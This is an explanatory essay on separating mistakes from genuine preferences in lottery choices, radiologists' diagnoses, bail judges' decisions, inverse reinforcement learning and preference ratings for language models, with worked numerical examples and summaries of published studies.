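Suppose a woman has only a rough sense of what a lottery is worth to her, but knows that lotteries of this size are usually worth about $12. If she gives equal weight to her rough sense and the usual value, she will value a lottery that feels worth $22 at $17, and one that feels worth $3 at $7.50. She will seem to give too little weight to large probabilities and too much to small ones, even though she has no unusual attitude to probability and is making good use of what she knows.

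When someone is unsure what a lottery is worth to her, whether her choices are improvable depends on what we assume a planner choosing for her would know. The planner in Bernheim and colleagues' definition fully knows her objectives, so it would know what each lottery is worth to her and could choose better. Enke and Graeber have in mind a planner who shares her uncertainty about her preferences and would therefore choose as she does. More experiments can't settle which planner is the right standard, but they could show whether her uncertainty disappears with more time or practice.

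### When several methods agree

Enke and Graeber would call a pattern a mistake only when several independent methods support that conclusion. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence if they can all go wrong for the same reason.

Suppose half of all choices are mistakes, and a method flags 80% of the mistakes and 20% of the sound choices. A choice it flags has an 80% chance of being a mistake. If a second method with the same accuracy also flags the choice, and the two methods' errors are unrelated, the chance rises to 94%. If the two methods always make the same errors, it stays at 80%. A participant who has stopped paying attention may report low confidence, answer repeated questions inconsistently and misvalue riskless payments. Agreement between those three measures would be weaker evidence of a mistake than if their errors were unrelated.

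Enke and Graeber cite their earlier work with Ryan Oprea on hyperbolic discounting of money as a case where the evidence does converge. The pattern was stronger in people who were less certain of their choices and in those who answered repeated questions less consistently. People also behaved similarly in problems that required the same calculations but involved no delay. Making the choices more complex strengthened the pattern.

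The last result is especially useful because the experimenters caused the change. Sozou's model attributes hyperbolic discounting to doubts about whether a promised payment will arrive, but presenting the same payment in a more complicated way gives people no obvious new reason for such doubts. The evidence suggests that complexity contributes to hyperbolic discounting in these experiments, though it doesn't show that all impatience about money is a mistake.

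There is no similar agreement about small-stakes risk aversion or the common ratio effect. The evidence gives little reason to override people's choices in either case, particularly when they understand the options.

A choice could be improvable even if no method flags it. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of someone who dislikes risk but finds it tiring to work out how much a given risk matters to her. She may decide to compare the lotteries' average payoffs instead. She could fill in every table correctly and choose the larger sum in every riskless task, and her choices between lotteries would look like those of someone who doesn't mind risk.

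## How can experts' skill be separated from their priorities?

Many decisions that experts make at work have a right answer, unlike most choices between lotteries. A patient has pneumonia or doesn't, and a defendant released before trial comes back to court or doesn't. If experts receive their cases almost at random and some outcomes come to light later, an observer can begin to separate an expert's skill (how accurately their evidence and judgment track the truth) from their priorities (how bad they consider each kind of error).

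### Two doctors with the same priorities

Suppose that a quarter of patients are ill, and that two doctors, Adler and Berg, both treat anyone whose chance of illness exceeds 0.2. This threshold implies that both consider a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. Adler reads scans perfectly, so out of 1,000 patients she treats exactly the 250 who are ill.

Berg sees signs of illness in 80% of ill patients and in 30% of healthy ones. A patient with these signs has a 47% chance of being ill and a patient without them has a 9% chance, so she treats everyone with signs and nobody else. Out of 1,000 patients, she treats 425, of whom 225 are healthy, and leaves 50 ill patients untreated.

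Treatment rates alone can't show whether Berg, who treats 42.5% of patients to Adler's 25%, worries more about missing an illness or reads scans less well. If she read scans as well as Adler and merely worried more, she would treat everyone Adler treats and perhaps some others, so she would miss nobody.

Whether Berg's choices could be improved depends on what counts as her information. If only her impressions count, the difference between the doctors is structural, because a planner who knew only whether Berg had seen signs of illness would treat the same 425 patients. If the scans count too, Berg is making errors of analysis, because a planner who could study them would do as well as Adler. In either case, changing her priorities would not make her more accurate.

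### What an ROC curve shows

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results that an expert with a given level of skill can achieve. It plots the share of ill patients the expert treats (the true positive rate) against the share of healthy patients the expert treats (the false positive rate). Berg has three main options:

| Whom Berg treats | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | When this is her best option |
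|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | A miss is less than 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Patients with signs of illness | 80% | 30% | A miss is 1.1 to 10.5 times as bad |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | A miss is more than 10.5 times as bad |

Straight lines between these points complete her curve, because she could also treat, for example, a random half of the patients with signs. Adler can reach a point that Berg cannot, treating all ill patients and no healthy ones. A more skilled expert has a higher curve, and an expert's priorities determine which point on her own curve she chooses. If two experts' curves cross, neither expert is better for every purpose.

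We can learn little about Berg's priorities from her behaviour, since she would treat the same patients if she considered one error anywhere from 1.1 to 10.5 times as bad as the other. An expert who can distinguish many degrees of suspicion has a smoother curve, and its slope at the point she chooses indicates how she weighs the two errors.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, use this reasoning to test whether experts have the same skill. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled and have similar patients, but one treats more of them. On balance, each extra patient she treats is either ill, which means one miss fewer, or healthy, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. If t is the share of patients a doctor treats and m is the share she misses, then

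−1 ≤ (m₂ − m₁)/(t₂ − t₁) ≤ 0

For Adler and Berg, the ratio is 0.05/0.175, or about 0.29. Because it is positive, they can't be equally skilled, and the one who treats more must be less skilled if we can rank them at all. A ratio below −1 would mean that the doctor who treats more is more skilled. A ratio between −1 and 0 doesn't show whether their skills differ, because both equally and unequally skilled doctors can produce it.

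### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan and colleagues applied this test to about 4.7 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, taken between 1999 and 2015. The X-rays usually went to whichever of the 3,199 radiologists was on call. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days.

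A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, compared with 12.3% for one at the 90th percentile. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. As with Adler and Berg, differences in priorities alone can't explain this.

False alarms are harder to count because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. Random assignment helps because it should give each radiologist about the same share of ill patients, S. The share of patients who are ill and treated is then S − m, and the share who are healthy and treated is t − (S − m). In Berg's case, these are 25 − 5 = 20% and 42.5 − 20 = 22.5%. Chan and colleagues estimate that S was 5.1% for the radiologists' patients. With fewer assumptions, they can say only that it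 was between 1.5% and 7.3%, but the evidence of unequal skill doesn't depend on the exact figure.

To estimate priorities as well, they built a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy version of the patient's true condition and chooses how suspicious an X-ray must look before she diagnoses pneumonia. The correlation between what radiologists saw and the true condition averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio ranged from 5.60 to 7.91, which corresponds to decision thresholds from about 15% down to 11%.

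Chan and colleagues then simulated giving all the radiologists the same skill while leaving their priorities unchanged. This reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same priorities while leaving their skill unchanged reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. These percentages depend on the model, but the finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more does not.

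Skill in this sense is broader than talent. The more accurate radiologists were older, read more chest X-rays, spent longer on their reports, and wrote shorter ones. Some of the difference in skill may therefore come from effort, and some from how clearly radiologists explain their findings to the treating doctor.

The estimated priorities may also conceal mistakes. A radiologist who overestimates her own accuracy will usually diagnose too few patients, and so will one who is less concerned about missing cases. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that what their model estimates as a preference can be a false belief about one's own skill. To correct such a radiologist, one would have to know which it was, because showing her the cases she had missed might change a false belief but not a considered view about the drawbacks of antibiotics.

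### Did the radiologists have similar patients?

The test can mislead if some experts get harder cases. Suppose a third doctor, Carr, reads scans exactly as well as Berg and uses the same threshold, but works where 40% of patients are ill. Carr treats 50% of all patients and misses the illness in 8%, compared with 42.5% and 5% for Berg. An observer who assumed that their patients were similar would wrongly conclude that Carr was less skilled.

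Chan and colleagues therefore checked whether 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders predicted which radiologist read the X-ray. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, but predicted the radiologist much less strongly. Across all 104 hospital sites, radiologists with high diagnosis rates received patients who were slightly more likely to have missed pneumonia. At 44 sites where radiologists had patients of similar ages, this difference was negligible, and the link between diagnosing more and missing more was even stronger. The result also held under all 1,024 combinations of controls for patient characteristics. Unrecorded differences could still matter, but these checks make it unlikely that sicker patients explain the main finding.

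A later diagnosis is also an imperfect measure of a miss. Some patients may have gone to a hospital outside the veterans' system, and others may have developed pneumonia after the X-ray. Chan and colleagues found similar main results when they looked only at patients who relied heavily on veterans' hospitals, and when they counted only misses that led to a hospital admission. Their model also allows for pneumonia that no radiologist could have seen at the first visit.

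### Why a uniform guideline can do harm

Suppose a hospital notices that Adler treats 25% of patients with excellent results and tells Berg to do the same. Berg can't tell which of her 425 patients with signs of illness are ill, so she has to pick 250 of them at random to treat. She now treats about 118 ill patients and 132 healthy ones, and misses about 132 ill patients instead of 50. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, her errors are now as bad as about 662 false alarms, compared with 425 before.

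Chan and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a rule that every radiologist must diagnose pneumonia at the same level of suspicion. Even the best such rule did worse than letting radiologists choose for themselves, because it reduced false alarms but increased misses, which do more harm. A planner who assumed that all radiologists were equally skilled would have expected a modest improvement from the rule.

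Less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose more patients when misses are harmful and they are unsure what they have seen. Gentzkow, a fellow at Stanford's SIEPR, says in the institute's summary of the research, *Missed diagnoses*, that some doctors diagnose many patients "because they just aren't sure". But a radiologist who learned nothing from X-rays should diagnose nobody, because they would put every patient's chance of pneumonia at 5%, below the typical threshold of 13%.

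In the simulations, setting a different cut-off for each level of skill improved results only slightly, while training or selecting radiologists to raise the lowest skill levels improved them much more. Having two radiologists combine their judgments closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis, assuming their errors are unrelated. A uniform rule becomes more attractive if radiologists' priorities are very different from those the health system wants.

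### Can any priorities justify a judge's decisions?

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial faces a similar choice, but her priorities may vary from case to case. For example, she may be more lenient with young defendants. She may also learn something in the courtroom that isn't in any record. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asks whether any combination of priorities and private information could justify the decisions of judges in New York City.

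Without further assumptions, any record of decisions is consistent with rational choice. Rambachan shows that this holds if every recorded characteristic can affect a judge's priorities. It also holds if detained defendants could have behaved in any way if released, since the judge might have known exactly who would miss court.

Testing for mistakes therefore requires two assumptions. The first, which economists call an exclusion restriction, is that some recorded characteristics, such as earlier missed court dates, affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how bad she considers each kind of error. The second is some limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released.

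Randomly assigning defendants to judges can limit the range of plausible failure rates among the people a judge detained. Suppose a strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants with short criminal records, and 5 of the 50 fail to appear. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 fail to appear. If the lenient judge had released all 100, between 12 and 22 would have failed to appear, depending on how the 10 she detained would have behaved. The strict judge's group should contain a similar number. Subtracting the 5 who failed to appear after she released them leaves between 7 and 17 of the 50 people she detained, or 14% to 34%.

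Suppose the strict judge also hears defendants of the same race and age who have longer records, and 40% of those she releases fail to appear. If she predicts risk correctly and releases only people whose risk is below some threshold, that threshold must be at least 40%. But if she detains only people whose risk is above the threshold, it can't be higher than 34%, the highest possible average risk among the people with short records whom she detained, so no threshold meets both conditions. Private information could explain why she treated two people with the same record differently, but it couldn't remove this contradiction.

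She could therefore have detained the same number of people and had fewer missed court dates by releasing more defendants with short records and fewer with long ones. Rambachan tests for such misrankings among defendants who are alike in every respect that may affect the judge's priorities.

### Judges who fail the test

Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York data from 2008 to 2013. He used other judges' cases to predict each defendant's risk of failing to appear, then sorted defendants into ten risk levels, because grouping them by every combination of recorded characteristics would have left only about four cases in each group. He then compared released defendants in the riskier half with detained defendants in the safer half.

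| What may affect the judge's priorities | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No defendant characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction keeps the chance of wrongly failing even one judge at 5%. Rambachan concludes that at least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic prediction mistakes. The others may also have made mistakes, because the limits on what detained defendants would have done allow many explanations for these judges' decisions. The 25 busiest judges may also differ from the other 240 in the data.

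The judges who failed the test treated defendants with very low and very high predicted risk too much alike. The test does not show why. A judge may have overlooked part of the record, for example, or relied on a misleading stereotype.

### Unseen objectives and unseen facts

Rambachan's test allows for hidden facts that only help a judge predict what a defendant will do, but not for those that also change her priorities. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives the example of family circumstances, which are missing from the data. A single parent might be more likely to miss a court date, and a judge might also think it especially harmful to detain a parent. She could then knowingly release a high-risk defendant. With enough such cases, she would fail the test without making any prediction mistakes.

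A judge might also be trying to prevent something other than missed court dates. New York's system asked judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. A judge who detained people because she expected them to commit new crimes might seem to misjudge that risk. Rambachan found similar results when he counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. This makes the explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out other aims a judge might have.

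Researchers can also base the exclusion restriction on what the law allows judges to consider. In that case, a judge who fails the test either predicts badly or has priorities that the law forbids. A court might want to correct both, but only bad prediction is a mistake by the judge's own standards. Training in statistics would do little to change the decisions of a judge who understands the risks and rejects the law's priorities.

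Rambachan and Ludwig add that New York made major changes to its bail rules in 2019, so the results may not apply to its judges today.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Many courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk and a recommendation to release or detain. A judge may override the recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people overall, or because she thinks the algorithm is wrong about a particular defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

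Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and we compare them with the 700 whom the algorithm ranks as safest. If she had followed the algorithm's ranking and differed only in how strict her cut-off was, she would have released the same 700 people. If more of the people she releases miss court or commit new crimes than of the algorithm's 700, she has ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm.

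In the large US city that Angelova and colleagues studied, overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Unlike Berg's record, these findings are evidence that the judges could have made better choices. The judges could see the algorithm's recommendation, whereas Berg had no better reading of the scan to rely on. A judge who wanted only to reduce misconduct, and whose overrides usually increased it, would have done better to override less often. She may not have known this, because judges never see what detained defendants would have done if released.

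The 90% and 20% figures come from different places and different tests, so they are not rival estimates of how many judges make mistakes. A judge fails Rambachan's test only if no combination of permitted priorities and private information could justify her decisions. Angelova and colleagues ask whether a judge does worse than a particular algorithm, which is a much easier test to fail. Their result also requires stronger assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve.

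Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were also similar for defendants of different races and ages and for charges of different severity. A judge with an unusual aim unrelated to all of these could still look less skilled than she is.

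### Filling in the missing outcomes

To evaluate the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened if it had released people whom judges detained. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of similar defendants see misconduct among 14%, 16% and 18% of those they release. Extending this linear trend to a 100% release rate suggests that 20% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. With the most lenient judges' records alone, we could conclude only that the figure is between 16.2% and 26.2%, because we don't know how many of the tenth they detained would have committed misconduct.

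The line gives a more precise answer, but it could be wrong if the people whom even lenient judges detain are unusually dangerous. Rambachan notes that such estimates can be sensitive to the line's shape when no judge releases nearly everyone, and so uses a range. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they tried several shapes, and when they used a range for the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

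The same method can show whether a difference between groups reflects risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used random assignment to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants in New York City, including those who were detained. They attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates to the decisions' unequal effect on the two groups, rather than to differences in misconduct risk. Neither release rates alone nor misconduct rates among released defendants could have shown this.

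### What do the better judges know?

Judges who did better than the algorithm used the recorded facts in much the same way as other judges and overrode the algorithm about as often. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the two groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

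The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. That arrest is very weak evidence about the next defendant. If it had led judges to care more about preventing crime, they should have become stricter without ranking defendants less accurately. But the researchers detected no change in misconduct at a given release rate, so this evidence can't fully distinguish an overreaction from a change in priorities.

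Research in other professions also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of skill. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Abaluck and others found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were not justified by how much patients stood to benefit. But Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

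## What goes wrong when a model misreads people's mistakes?

A court that wants its judges to detain fewer low-risk defendants has to predict how the judges would respond to training or a new law, which depends on why they detain these defendants now. Training should change their decisions if they are acting on a false belief that it corrects, while a new law should change them if it alters the circumstances the judges are responding to. A model that assumes a false belief and a model that assumes a rational response can fit every past decision equally well and still give opposite forecasts.

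### The same data, opposite advice

Suppose 1,000 commuters drive to work, which takes 50 minutes. A train leaves every 40 minutes, and the ride takes 40 minutes. The commuters may wrongly believe that the ride takes 60 minutes, and would time their arrival at the station to avoid waiting. Or they may know that it takes 40 minutes but be unable to time their arrival, so they would wait 20 minutes on average. In both cases they expect the train to take 60 minutes in total, so they drive.

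| Change | If they have a false belief | If they would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign publicises the true length of the ride | They compare 40 minutes with 50 and take the train | They knew already and keep driving |
| Trains run every 10 minutes | They still compare 60 minutes with 50 and drive | They compare 45 minutes with 50 and take the train |
| The campaign or the extra service ends | Those who learned the truth stay on the train | Those who switched go back to driving |

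A railway should advertise if it accepts the false-belief model, and buy trains instead if it accepts the waiting model. A trial campaign in one town might show which model is right. A failed campaign would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the commuters may not have seen or believed the advertisements.

Policymakers often have no past trial of a policy to learn from. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danes' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such models assume that people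 choose rationally given their beliefs. If buyers underestimated their petrol bills, such a model could make them appear to care little about running costs, and its forecasts could fail once buyers learned what they really spent on petrol.

### Machines that infer what people want

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to help people. Writing down a reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is hard. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program infers people's reward function from their actions. It can then plan for situations those people never faced, which a program that only copies them can't do reliably. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and hills. The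 resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

Under noisy rationality, which most such programs assume, the probability of action a is

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(a′))

Q(a) is how much the action is worth to the person, including its later consequences, and the sum covers all the available actions. β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best action. If one lunch is worth 2 and another is worth 1, the person picks the better lunch 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. The program runs this calculation backwards, from choices to values. If someone picks one lunch 73% of the time and the program assumes that β is 1, it infers that this lunch is worth 1 more than the other.

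### A walk past the doughnut shop

Noisy rationality allows for random slips, but many human errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman walking to lunch. She skips the nearest doughnut shop and takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route goes past another branch of the doughnut shop, and she eats there instead.

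Hyperbolic discounting can explain the walk if she doesn't foresee how her preferences will change on the way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5, lunch at the café is worth 10, and a reward d minutes away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. The nearest doughnut shop is 3 minutes away, the other branch is 4 and the café is 6.

| Where she is | Value of the nearest doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
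| At the start | 5/4 = 1.25 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| At the door of the second branch | 5 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

She values the café more, so she sets out for it, but she gives in at the door of a doughnut shop because she can have a doughnut right away. A program that doesn't allow for temptation infers that she loves doughnuts, so it has to treat her walking past the first shop as a mistake.

A program that does allow for it infers that she values the café more. If a doughnut is worth 5, the café must be worth between 8.75 and 15. If she valued it less, she would have gone straight to the nearest doughnut shop, and if she valued it more, she would have walked on. Even with the right model of her, the program can't narrow the range further from her behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this kind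 of ambiguity in agents whose discount rate, like hers, isn't constant.

Evans and colleagues also tested their program on three outings by a fictional diner, who ate doughnuts on two of them and on the third took a longer route to a café that avoided the tempting doughnut shop. Noisy rationality alone implies that the diner preferred doughnuts. When the program allowed for temptation, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is close to an even split. Their agreement can't show that the program was right, because a fictional diner has no real preferences to check.

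When people knew nothing else about the woman who gave in, many offered explanations other than temptation. She might not have known that the nearer shop was open, or might have preferred the second branch's doughnuts. If she didn't know about the nearer shop, she should use it once someone tells her. If she was tempted, telling her will make little difference, but a route that avoids the second branch should get her to the café.

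### Serving the error or overriding the person

If a woman gives in to temptation and buys a doughnut, a lunch app that treats the purchase as her real preference might send her past the shop every day with a voucher. She would then buy more doughnuts, which the app would count as further evidence that she wants them. Accurate predictions don't prevent this mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, and a model could predict every cigarette while still being wrong about what that person values.

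Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. But a program that attributed the behaviour to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

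Guessing can also look like a preference for risk. Suppose two groups of children choose the safer of two gambles 80% of the time when they think about it, and half the time when they guess. If one group guesses on 10% of questions and the other on 40%, they will choose the safe gamble 77% and 68% of the time. Someone using a model that ignores guessing would conclude that the second group likes risk more. *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing* (Petrova, 2026) describes a large study of children in which a supposed difference between boys and girls disappeared once guessing was taken into account.

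Treating a wish as an error does a different kind of harm, because it overrides someone who has chosen well. Suppose the app could steer the diner in the three-outings example away from the doughnut shop. If there is a 0.59 chance that the diner really prefers the café, steering is better only if overriding a real doughnut lover is less than about 1.4 times (0.59/0.41) as bad as failing to help someone who is tempted. If it is twice as bad, the app should leave the diner alone or ask. A uniform guideline can do similar harm to doctors by stopping the less certain ones from being suitably cautious.

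The noise in the formula raises the same question. Suppose soup is worth 1 to a man on average, salad is worth 0, and β is 1, so he orders soup 73% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the salads as slips. Economists use the same formula but, as Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that he picks what is best for him each day for reasons the observer can't see. His orders are the same under either assumption. If the salads are slips, a machine that always ordered soup would raise the average value of his lunch from 0.73 to 1. If he has his reasons, his own choices are worth ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31 on average, and the machine would reduce this to 1.

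### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data. Simulated characters moved around a grid in which some squares were good and others bad, and each character had a known way of planning. Since any behaviour fits any objective if the planner can be anything at all, the program needed some help. In one version it saw 7,000 tasks in which it knew the character's objectives, learned how the character planned, and then inferred the objectives in 1,000 other tasks. The score is the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred objectives:

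| Character | Program assumes perfect planning | Program assumes noisy rationality | Program learns the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Doesn't foresee temptation | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Doesn't foresee temptation, and slips at random | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Is overconfident, and slips at random | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 12 characters | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

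Another version was given none of the objectives. It started from the assumption that the character planned perfectly, then adjusted, and scored about 86% on average. Without that starting assumption, it scored 3%.

Learning the bias had a drawback, because the program used a neural network that could only approximate planning. With an exact planner, the score for the perfect character rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner scored 96% with the character who didn't foresee temptation, although the planner didn't account for temptation either. But it did very badly with some characters who slipped at random. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the methods available in 2019.

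Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that errors can also make objectives easier to infer. They simulated drivers who wanted to drive at different speeds. Those who planned far ahead merged into traffic similarly whatever speed they wanted, so a robot learned almost nothing by watching them. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. By watching the most short-sighted drivers, a robot that knew they were short-sighted gained about half of the information it needed to identify their objectives.

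Similarly, Adler reads scans so accurately that her choices don't reveal how she weighs a miss against a false alarm. If she were unsure about many scans, her choices would show how suspicious a scan must look before she flags it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a general version of this point, which can hold even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan, Critch and Dragan had the robot assume noisy rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she never considers a larger one further away. The robot then wrongly concludes that the larger reward isn't worth much more to her. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength led to better results than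 assuming noisy rationality. The people were simulated, because nobody knows real people's true objectives well enough to check the robot's answer.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

Small errors about behaviour can become large errors about value. If β is 1, someone who picks an option once in 1,000 times values it 6.9 less than the alternative, and someone who picks it once in a million times values it 13.8 less. The two people behave almost identically, but the second person's gap in value is twice the first's. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2022 that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred objectives. They also found plausible conditions under which the error in the objectives grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

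*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that small errors do little harm if an objective close to the real one explains what the person does in every setting. What the program learns will then work about as well in a new setting as the person's own behaviour would. Getting only β wrong is fairly harmless. If the program assumes 1 when the truth is 2, every inferred gap in value doubles, but the ranking stays the same. The paper's result doesn't cover a person whose temptations can't be explained by any single objective close to the real one.

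Other recent work tries to model particular errors. Suppose someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee thinks only about keeping it level and moves it over a laptop. An ordinary program would infer that she doesn't mind the risk to the laptop. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) estimates which features of a task a person was paying attention to. It can then treat the first demonstration as weak evidence about the laptop, ask her to pay attention to the laptop, and give more weight to her next demonstration. The researchers set these weights using simulated feedback, so it is unclear how well they fit real people.

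*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that most methods also assume a person's behaviour stays fixed. A newcomer who tries every restaurant in town is partly experimenting, and a program that treats those early meals as settled choices will misjudge her tastes.

### Ratings from people who know or want different things

Developers also train language models on people's ratings. Typically, raters compare two answers, and a program gives each answer a score so that

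P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the noisy-rationality formula for two options with β equal to 1. If the developers pool the ratings, the program treats many raters as one person who sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident but wrong answer about a medicine, and the other 30%, who are pharmacists, prefer the correct one. The wrong answer will score higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Now suppose 70% prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and all the raters know the subject equally well. The short answer will also score 0.85 higher. The model should follow the minority in the first case and give each user the kind of answer they want in the second, but you can't tell the cases apart from the scores. Telling the raters the facts about the medicine and asking again could help distinguish them, because the majority should shrink only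 in the first case.

Pooling also hides how much people care. If 60% of users gain 1 from answer A and 40% lose 10, the average user loses 3.4. A still gets the higher score if everyone votes for the answer that suits them. More ratings from the same mix of people would make the score more precise without correcting either problem.

### Do language models overestimate people?

A language model that predicts or interprets people's choices must also account for how often they make mistakes. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict monkeys'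 choices instead, GPT-4o came closer to what people had chosen.

The models also assumed that people were rational when they inferred people's preferences from their choices. When GPT-4o inferred what someone liked from the set of objects they chose, its answers had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a rational model. They had a correlation of 0.97 with the inferences that people drew from the same choices, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Human judges may therefore approve of a model's reading of someone's behaviour because they make the same mistake.

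Games give similar results. In one, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of others, they all choose 0. But if the average is 30, the best choice is 20, which beats 0. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play against opponents described to match the human groups in earlier experiments. The models tended to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says that they often lose by playing "too smart". The models also reasoned imperfectly, failing to work out that 0 can never do worse than another number when there are only two players.

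These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to later ones. The evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default, but in their own choices rather than in their forecasts of people's choices. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that language models compute the rational choice and leave out people's usual departures from it. If so, they can stand in for people only where those departures are small.

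Simulated customers can also miss a real customer's objection to a product. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), one person doubted that a product's plant-based ingredients would protect well enough. A simulated respondent may instead count those ingredients in the product's favour, because the description presents them as an advantage. A company that relied on such answers would conclude that customers wanted the ingredients they objected to.

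Training a model on what people actually did can help. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites a model trained on responses from past social science experiments. Its answers matched the distribution of people's responses 36% better than those of the model it started from. But such a model can learn to predict people's mistakes without learning that they are mistakes, unless the training data also record which choices people regretted or would have changed with better information.

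## How can an AI system's errors be told from its responses to circumstances?

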